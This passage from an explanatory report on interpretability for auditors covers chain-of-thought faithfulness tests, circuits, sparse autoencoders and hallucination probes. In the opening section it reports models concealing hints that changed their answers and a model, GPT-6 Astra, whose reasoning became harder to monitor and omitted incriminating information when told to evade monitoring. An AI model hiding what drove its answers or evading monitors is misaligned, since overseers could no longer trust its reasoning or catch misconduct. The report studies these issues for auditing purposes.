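In early tests, models usually failed to mention the hints that had changed their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the hint was a black square, which marked the right answer in a series of easy examples and then appeared beside one option in the real question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where it switched its answer. Three reasoning models mentioned it in 17%, 25% and 35% of such cases. With a wider set of hints, Chen and colleagues (2025) found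 rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Text hints switched the answer to the suggested wrong option 10,276 times, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The lowest rate for a model was 39.7% and the highest 89.9%, with no clear link to model size. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

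| Hint | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden-looking data tags name this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models mentioned hints from improper sources more often than hints that applied social pressure. This is a problem for an agency because a caseworker who types "I think this claimant is ineligible" is applying social pressure.

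These percentages are rough. Another language model produced the figures in the table by judging whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A different method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, presumably because it counted any mention of the professor. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% in Young's study, against 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

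Some of the unacknowledged switches may also have happened by chance. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and answers can change between identical runs. In another version of the test, which added no text and only moved the wrong option to first place, 186 answers switched to it. If about as many of the 650 switches in the first row of the table happened by chance, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50%.

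The final answer omits much more than the reasoning before it, so a reviewer who sees only the answer misses most of what the reasoning would have revealed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 switched answers by where the model mentioned the hint. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned it in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned it in neither.

Planted hints can expose an omission, but to find out whether the written steps affected the answer, a researcher has to change them. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young cites, cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the final answer varied widely between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a made-up thought, such as a reason to avoid naming Einstein, and checks whether the model later discloses that the thought influenced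 its answer. In the running example, the reasoning might include the sentence "Batkin is a well-known grandmaster". If a researcher deletes that sentence and the model still answers "chess", the sentence was not the reason for the answer.

Incomplete reasoning can still help people notice bad behaviour, and AI companies monitor it for that purpose, but this monitoring may be getting less dependable. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. This evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written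 reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts fear that a design technique used in Astra will spread, and that later versions of the technique could make models' reasoning completely unreadable.

### Features inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. Researchers want to read concepts such as "basketball" or "unfamiliar name" from these numbers, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept.

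The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in by giving each concept its own direction. Three concepts can share two numbers if their directions point to the corners of a triangle, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If the activations are $(1, 0)$, only the first concept gives a positive reading. If the second and third occur together, the activations add up to $(-1, 0)$ and each gives a reading of 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well as long as few concepts occur at once.

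A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations $x$ as a sum of directions $d_j$, which researchers call features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $b$ is a fixed starting point. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately while using few features at once. They then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

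Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method to look for features that register whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they then calculated

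$$\text{separation} = \text{share of known names on which it is active} - \text{share of unknown names on which it is active}$$

and the reverse for features of unknown names. The best features, in the middle layers, worked across all four subjects. One was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

That result is only a correlation. A feature that registered odd spellings would also be active on many unfamiliar names, even if the model never used it to decide whether to answer. A causal test changes the feature and leaves the question the same, so a change in the output can't be due to a difference between questions. Researchers can do this by steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations:

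$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They can also use ablation, which removes the feature. Steering shows whether a feature can produce a behaviour, and ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on it.

Ferrando and colleagues did both with the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100%, and it also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Editing the model's weights so that no component could write to this feature made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

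The steering added a direction about twice as long as the model's own activations at that point. A change that large could disrupt a model whatever its direction, so the researchers compared the results with steering along ten random features. The ablation is more convincing evidence for a regulator because it shows that refusals depended on the feature without moving the activations so far outside their usual range.

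### Circuits

A feature account of the Batkin error would be that the model represented the name as familiar. A circuit account must also include the steps that led from there to the answer "chess".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model, an approximate copy in which 30 million features replace part of the original. For a given prompt, they mapped how active features influenced one another and the output. Because the copy is imperfect, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in the original model.

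Researchers got a clear result when they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their map of the model's computation included an intermediate step for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated features for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Anthropic used this method on the question about Batkin. In Claude, a group of features that leads to "I can't answer" is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature, which suppresses that default and lets the model answer. Batkin's name didn't activate that feature enough, so the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

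The same error can happen without any intervention when a model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name can suppress the default refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Auditors can test whether, as this explanation predicts, a model is more likely to invent facts about people whose names appear often in its training data but whose details rarely do than about completely obscure people.

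Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components behind the choice between answering and abstaining in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured that choice before the model wrote anything:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The two terms are the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive $\Delta$ means that the model leans towards answering, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a $\Delta$ of 3.25, which at a temperature of 1 makes the answer token about 26 times as likely as the abstention token.

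The researchers used three sets of 1,000 questions. One set included questions with no definite answer, and the other two included questions whose supporting text lacked the information needed to answer them. On average, $\Delta$ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.81. The models' activations therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable, but the models still leaned towards answering between 11% and 41% of the unanswerable ones.

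The researchers then gave every component an adjustable dial between on and off. They tuned the dials to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing all the dials first towards on, and then towards off. The components whose dials resisted this pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of those examined. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

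Making either group up to three times stronger shifted the balance between two kinds of error:

| Components made stronger | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answer-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

This confirms that the components influence the choice, but the model hardly improved, because each gain on one kind of question came with a similar loss on the other.

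The ablation results show why auditors shouldn't rely on a component's label. When the researchers disabled the "answer-promoting" components, 31.7% of decisions changed from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% changed the other way, which is the opposite of what the label implies. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components help to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so removing them makes the models worse at telling the two apart. AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random components were removed.

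This account also differs from Anthropic's. In Claude, refusal is the default and a familiar name suppresses it, while in the ten open models the tendency to answer builds up first and abstention comes later. Both accounts could be right, since the models, questions and methods differed, and none of the three question sets was specifically about unfamiliar people. But an auditor can't assume that a mechanism found in one model explains the same error in another. Even repeated analyses of a single model may find different circuits.

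Current circuit accounts also cover only a small part of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published successful cases, so their examples make the method look more dependable than it is. Anthropic says that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a case file can run to thousands. The 5.2% figure in the commit-abstain study measures the size of the circuit, not the share of errors it explains. That circuit concerns only whether to answer, so it doesn't explain wrong answers to answerable questions.

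### Full reverse-engineering or simpler tools

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes "ambitious" interpretability, which aims for a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims for tools that help with a specific safety task.

The argument for seeking a complete account of a model's mechanism is that models often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think to test for. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model could do well on a test full of anglers' photos and fail on fish in the sea. They also cite a small model that learned to do a type of addition using a Fourier transform, a mathematical technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only after the model had learned it. A complete account could let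 someone predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, which no finite set of tests can do by itself.

However, sparse autoencoders, the main tool for this work, have had weak results. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features had missed a large part of what the model used. Sparse autoencoders are also expensive to train, and Sharkey and colleagues report that they often have no usable feature for the concept a practical task needs. There are exceptions, including one feature that identified ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the dataset's official labels.

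Some laboratories have changed their research priorities as a result. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was putting less emphasis on sparse autoencoders, after simpler probes did better at detecting harmful requests. A probe only has to find a pattern that correlates with the property of interest, so it can be useful even if nobody can explain how the model produces that pattern.

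The commit-abstain study directly compares the two approaches. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the circuit's components to decide when a model should abstain. It made the right choice in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own preferences, and cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. A classifier trained on the same number of random components was right in only 69.4% of cases, so finding the circuit helped. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's activations without looking for a circuit, averages about 79% on the same tests.

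Two extra points may not justify the work of finding a circuit if an agency only wants to send doubtful answers to a person. The work is easier to justify if the agency needs to know why the classifier fails on a new kind of claim, but Nguyen and colleagues haven't yet shown that their circuit can explain such failures.

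## Can signals inside a model warn that an output is unreliable?

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and is meant to score wrong outputs higher than right ones. Published results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, and much of that variation comes from how researchers built the tests.

### How to build a probe

To build a probe for its claims tool, the benefits agency would first need past outputs labelled right or wrong. Researchers often automate the labelling. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 TriviaQA quiz questions to seven small models and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. Zhou and colleagues, in their study of misleading passages, had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference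 answer. A probe trained on such labels also learns the grader's mistakes.

Next, the agency runs each output through the model and records the activations at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. For Llama-3.3-70B that gives 8,192 numbers. The agency then fits a classifier, usually logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

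$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i h_i)}}$$

Here $h_i$ is an activation, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. For example, if two activations of 2 and −1 have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and the constant is −0.6, the sum is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. When a probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, some weights will fit coincidences in those examples, so the fitting procedure normally penalises large weights.

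The agency uses a second set of labelled outputs to pick a threshold, such as flagging everything above 60%, and measures the result on a third set. It also has to choose the layer without looking at the third set. If it tried all 80 layers of the model on the third set and reported the best score, that score would be too high, because some layers would do well by luck.

### Where the results conflict

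The widest comparison comes from Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, who ran 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. Most methods scored near chance on most of the datasets. Two probes stood out: SAPLMA, a 2023 design that reads one layer at the last token, and DRIFT, the researchers' own design, which compares activations at four layers. The table gives AUROC, and its last column is a control that looks only at the wording of the answers:

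| Dataset | SAPLMA | DRIFT | Token probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Legal cases | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on supplied documents) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 | – |

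Across twelve open models, both probes averaged 0.88 on HaluBench and about 0.7 on TruthfulQA. But neither did much better than chance on the medical, legal and document-based datasets, which most resemble high-stakes work. HaMI, the detector that nearly matched the circuit-based classifier in the commit-abstain study, scored 0.87 on HaluBench and between 0.46 and 0.52 on those three datasets.

Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.39 and another at 0.78. The method listed at 0.78 compares activations across ten repeated answers, and if its score is right, the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is wrong. DRIFT scores 0.55 on the medical set in the main table but 0.89 in an appendix. Another team should rerun the comparison before a regulator relies on any single number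 in it.

Token probabilities did well in some other tests, although they look almost useless in this comparison. Zhou and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA, about the same as their probes. On TruthfulQA, token probabilities fell to between 0.55 and 0.60, while probes on the last token scored 0.71 to 0.79. Roy and colleagues found that token probabilities beat probes on TriviaQA for the five largest of their seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.67 for probes.

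The choice of questions probably explains much of this. TruthfulQA collects falsehoods that people often repeat, so a model may well have learned to assign them high probability. An obscure quiz question is more likely to make it spread probability across several answers. In four of the six PARALLAX datasets, the model also read answers written by someone else, and the probability it assigns to their wording is a poor measure of its own uncertainty. An agency that can get token probabilities should therefore test them on its own outputs before paying for a probe.

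The most consistently high scores come from Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, who tested probes on three models and three datasets. The researchers averaged the activations for false answers and for true ones, then took the difference:

$$\delta = \text{average}_{\text{false}} - \text{average}_{\text{true}}$$

Scoring each answer only by how far its activations lie along $\delta$ gave an AUROC of 0.83. Logistic regression on all the activations reached 0.95, and none of the more elaborate designs did better. Removing $\delta$ reduced detection to chance. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing $\delta$ makes the two averages coincide, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to use.

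The studies largely agree that simple probes are enough. The simpler SAPLMA matched DRIFT in most of the PARALLAX tests, so a supplier who charges extra for a complex detector should show that it beats logistic regression on the buyer's own cases. But the 0.95 score comes from prepared pairs of true and false answers, and it did not hold for answers that a model wrote itself.

### What a probe may be learning instead

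A probe trained to separate true examples from false ones may learn some other difference between them that is easier to detect. For HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote a false answer to go with each true one. The text-only control in PARALLAX measures how similar the wording of the two answers is, without using the model, and it scored 0.98. The control uses the reference answer, which a deployed detector wouldn't have, so its high score suggests a problem with the dataset but doesn't prove that any particular probe relied on wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got more direct evidence by having the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, which lowered DRIFT's score from 0.96 to 0.62.

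Lee and colleagues saw an even larger drop in a small pilot. Their probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.94 on prepared pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions, but the direction $\delta$ from those pairs scored 0.48 on 817 answers the model had written itself.

A probe can also learn which task it is looking at. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-examined ReDeEP, then a leading detector. It had scored 0.73 on RAGTruth, which mixes three tasks. With the same model, Llama-2-7B, its score on each task was lower:

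| Task | Outputs with a hallucination | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.58 |

A rule that flagged only the business descriptions scored 0.71 on the whole dataset, almost as well as ReDeEP. The prompts for those descriptions contain data in JSON, a format full of brackets and labels, and a simple probe on the model's activations could pick them out perfectly. Similarly, if claims with the benefits agency's foreign-income form were harder for the model, a probe that only recognised the form would score well overall without showing which of those claims were wrong.

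### Moving a probe to new material

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole, but between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

Part of that drop might come from the labels, since people labeled RAGTruth and a language model labeled SQuAD. But the detectors also did badly, scoring 0.45 to 0.65, when the researchers trained them on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, with the same annotators throughout.

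A probe can even rank new outputs backwards. DRIFT scored 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth, so it tended to give right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. An agency that used it to choose answers for review would tend to send caseworkers the right answers instead of the wrong ones. The same design transferred better after training on HaluEval, scoring 0.73 on HaluBench.

Lee and colleagues found that $\delta$ pointed in almost unrelated directions on different datasets, with a similarity of 0.12 (1 means the same direction). The directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by subject, had a similarity of 0.85. They conclude that different datasets contain different kinds of hallucination. That may be right, but the two halves also share a format and writing style, so we can't rule out the simpler explanation that the probe responds to style.

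Retraining on local examples helps, but only partly. With 500 examples from the new dataset, probes for Mistral-7B averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues suggest looking for narrow, well-defined errors, such as a model answering questions about a name it doesn't recognise, instead of pursuing a general hallucination detector.

### Controls an auditor should ask for

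Each of these checks tests for a different way in which a probe's score can mislead:

| Control | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test on answers that the deployed model wrote itself | The probe only recognises prepared false answers |
| Report each task and type of case separately | The probe only recognises the type of case |
| Compare with a rule based on length, format or case type | A rule that needs no activations does as well |
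| Compare with token probabilities on the same outputs | A cheaper signal does as well |
| Train on one office or period and test on another | The pattern holds only where the probe was trained |
| Add "not" to statements, which reverses their truth | The probe responds to wording |
| Shuffle the labels and train again | A score well above 0.5 means that the test itself is faulty |

The check on negation comes from earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, which Dubanowska and colleagues cite. Negating sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

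A probe can pass several of these controls and still fail in use. When Lee and colleagues trained a probe on shuffled labels, it scored 0.50, as it should have, and answer length alone scored no more than 0.61. Their probe passed both checks, but its performance still collapsed on the model's own answers. An auditor with time for only one control should therefore use the one in the first row.

### How many alarms are real?

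Even a good probe produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. A probe catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the right outputs. It then raises 90 true alarms from the 100 wrong outputs and 495 false ones from the 9,900 right outputs. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real. In general,

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}$$

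where $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $c$ is the share of errors that the probe catches and $f$ is the share of right outputs that it flags.

The same probe looks far better on a typical test set such as HaluBench, where half the examples are wrong. At that rate, 95% of its alarms would flag real errors. A supplier could quote that figure honestly and still mislead a buyer whose tool is wrong 1% of the time.

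Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged output. A caseworker who checks the 585 flagged outputs, rather than all 10,000, will see 90 of the 100 errors. A random sample of 585 would include about six. But if the software blocks every flagged output, it withholds more than five right answers for each wrong one.

The probe in this example is also better than SAPLMA or DRIFT was on any of the six datasets. If scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier abstention example, its AUROC is about 0.98. Weaker probes do much worse on the same 10,000 outputs:

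| AUROC | Errors caught with 495 false alarms | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms needed to catch 90 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 90 | 15% | 495 |
| 0.91 | 60 | 11% | 2,670 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 5% | 6,220 |

If a detector scored 0.75, as SAPLMA did on TruthfulQA, the agency would have to review well over half of all outputs to find 90 of the 100 errors.

### Detecting an error does not repair it

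Steering models along the same direction in the activations corrected no wrong answers in tests by Roy and colleagues, though some developers hope to use it to correct answers as well as flag them. The researchers steered seven models both ways along the direction that separated wrong answers from right ones, just before each answer began. They tried six strengths on each model, for 42 settings in all.

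They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the intervention may have been too crude, since the main test changed only one layer at one position. A model that never learned a fact also can't produce it, however its activations change. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the probes were weak, with a best AUROC of 0.73. Correcting exactly zero wrong answers is surprising, because changing many of them should fix a few by luck. It could mean that the steering barely altered the text, so anyone repeating the test should count how many answers changed at all.

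Lee and colleagues report a more hopeful result. Removing their direction from Qwen2.5-7B made the model choose true answers more often on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and strengthening it made the model choose them less often. The two findings are compatible because choosing between given options is easier than producing a missing fact. Neither supports the claim that steering can generally fix hallucinations.

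A product that claims to fix flagged outputs therefore needs evidence that both its detection and its corrections work. In the example with 585 alarms, suppose the product rewrites every flagged output, correcting half of the 90 wrong ones but spoiling a tenth of the 495 right ones. That removes 45 errors and adds about 50, so the agency ends up with slightly more errors. A buyer should ask how many outputs went from wrong to right, how many went from right to wrong, and how many became refusals. Replacing a false answer with "I don't know" may well be safer, but the supplier shouldn't count it as a correction.

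Roy and colleagues recommend pairing a probe with abstention or a document search. A probe can use the model's activations before the first word is written, early enough to start a search, whereas token probabilities for the answer aren't available until the model generates it. The evidence for this advantage is thin so far. Before the first word, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Probing at that point was significantly better than probing four tokens later in two of the seven models, and in only one after allowing for the number of tests.

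### Using a probe as a monitor

A probe could serve as one check among several if the agency validates it on its own cases. Validation takes more labelled outputs than one would expect from the training figures. At a 1% error rate, 500 labelled outputs would contain about five errors, too few to train or test a probe. The agency could label more of the cases where it expects errors, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it estimates the alarm rates. Even with 30 errors, the estimate would be rough. If the probe caught 27 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The agency also has to keep checking a random sample of unflagged outputs to find errors the probe misses.

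The model version has to stay fixed between validations, because the probe's weights apply to one model's activations. On TruthfulQA, the best layer for Lee and colleagues' probe was the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. Roy and colleagues warn against assuming that a result from one large model holds for another. Neither team tested a probe before and after a model update, so these studies don't show how quickly a probe goes out of date. An agency that rents a model through a commercial service would usually depend on the provider to run the probe and report each change to the model.

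The agency should repeat the validation after every update, even one that seems purely technical, before it relies on the alarms again. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu stored Qwen3-32B in a compressed 4-bit format, some activations on one dataset came out as invalid values, and they had to switch to 8-bit. Roy and colleagues had to guard against a software mismatch that would have recorded every activation in one model as zero without an error message. A probe that receives only zeros gives every output the same score, so it flags either everything or nothing, depending on the threshold. Running a fixed set of known right and wrong outputs through the system would expose that fault before the first real case.

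## Would two auditors reach the same explanation?

An audit finding has to hold up when someone else checks it. Suppose two auditors examine the benefits agency's tool with the same software. One reports that the errors arise where the model reads the scanned table, and the other says they arise where it picks a benefit category. The agency then doesn't know what to fix, and a claimant who appeals can quote whichever report helps. The same disagreement between two research papers does less harm, because people can usually wait for further studies before acting.

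Interpretability researchers have already had a dispute like this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of how neural networks learn group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. In 2025, a third paper showed that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Regulators may have to make a decision before such a dispute is resolved.

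### One behaviour, many circuits

Researchers usually accept a circuit as an explanation if it can reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model, if the rest of the model fails without it, and if it is small. Several different circuits can pass all these tests, so the tests could not single out one explanation even with unlimited data. This problem is called non-identifiability.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows that many explanations can fit the same network. The researchers used a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly. Each could be read as a sequence of simpler logical steps in 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Going from two to five neurons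 per layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when one network had to learn several tasks, so a language model, which learns a great many, may have fewer possible explanations than its size suggests.

Two auditors could find different explanations for the same behavior in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a grammatical task called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They found one circuit, a set of connections inside the model that can perform the task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits got every example right, but they shared only 96 connections out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other.

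The second circuit does the task perfectly with only 8% of the first one's connections. But when either circuit was removed, the rest of the model got only about 46% right. An auditor who had found just the first circuit would probably mistake that result for proof that the model can't do the task without it.

### From a circuit to a filed statement

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much this would matter if a company had to put a circuit-based explanation in an official file, such as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It used the smallest version of GPT-2 and the same grammatical task. Mahale pre-registered the study, making the plan and pass marks public before running the main analysis.

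Anyone who looks for a circuit has to make choices that another competent analyst could reasonably make differently, a freedom known as analytic flexibility. Mahale varied seven such choices, drawing every option from published software, and planned to run all 18,480 valid combinations. One search method crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required score, so the remaining 7,561 produced an explanation.

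A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a statement for the file. In the main version, the statement says where most of the circuit lies in the model (early, middle or late layers) and how spread out it is (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale didn't use a language model to write them, because variation in its output would have been mixed up with the variation between circuits.

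The flip rate is the chance that two different analyses, picked at random, give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. If five of ten analysts say "early", three say "late" and two say "middle", the flip rate is $1 - (20+6+2)/90$, or 69%.

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a company may file an explanation. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement and $\alpha$ is the regulator's tolerance, the explanation passes when

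$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha$$

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to give the same statement. If 80% give "early" and 20% give "late", two auditors who each pick an analysis at random will disagree 32% of the time, which is more than the 20% tolerance might suggest. A tolerance of 5% would reduce that to about 10%.

The company lists the defensible choices itself, so it could also pass by keeping the list short or by filing a statement too vague to contradict. Mahale requires a citation for each choice, which helps with the first problem. The regulator would have to address the second by deciding how specific a statement must be.

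### How often the statements disagreed

The flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed set of components in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, contradicts the first by saying that the behaviour depends on a sparse set in the late layers. The explanation fails the filing rule at every tolerance Mahale tested (5%, 10% and 20%). Even the simplest statement for a member of the public, which has only two possible versions, had a flip rate of 39.5%.

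Making every analyst use the same option for one of the choices doesn't solve the problem:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Options tested | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| How to score a circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| How to switch off a connection | 7 | 70.1% |
| What the search tries to optimise | 6 | 70.2% |
| What score a circuit needs | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the text for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
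| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Circuit size mattered more than any of these. Leaving size out of the statement lowered the flip rate to 57.3%, and also restricting the comparison to circuits with the same number of connections lowered it further, to 27.1%.

The contradiction between "early" and "late" is therefore smaller than it first appears. Mahale's counts imply that at least 2,067 of the 3,107 analyses behind the most common statement produced circuits of 10,000 connections, nearly a third of all the connections in the model. The most frequent size was ten connections. Two auditors would surely notice this difference in size, and they could agree on a size before filing anything.

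Two auditors who agreed on a circuit size could still reach different explanations. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. The average is lower, at 27.1%, because it includes the largest circuits, which all produced the same statement.

The circuits the software found had a flip rate of 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of the same size, so they do contain information about the model. Ignoring size reverses the result, but only because large random circuits include a bit of everything and so always produce the same statement.

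This single-author preprint covers one task and one small model from 2019. Mahale planned to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, another small model, but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026. The results are also weighted toward one of the four scores, which 52% of the surviving analyses used. The study shows that defensible choices can change a filed explanation, but the 73.2% is weak evidence of how often that would happen with a current commercial model.

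### Could different circuits be doing the same thing?

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation, in which case the auditors would disagree only about wording. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give the best evidence for this. They extracted 75 circuits for a sequence-copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should write "D". They varied only how common the words were.

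The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each circuit also worked on the other group of words. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues also checked their tests on small models trained to follow two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference.

Mahale's reply is that the GPT-2 circuits don't behave alike. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for the agreement one would expect if the circuits' errors were unrelated:

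$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

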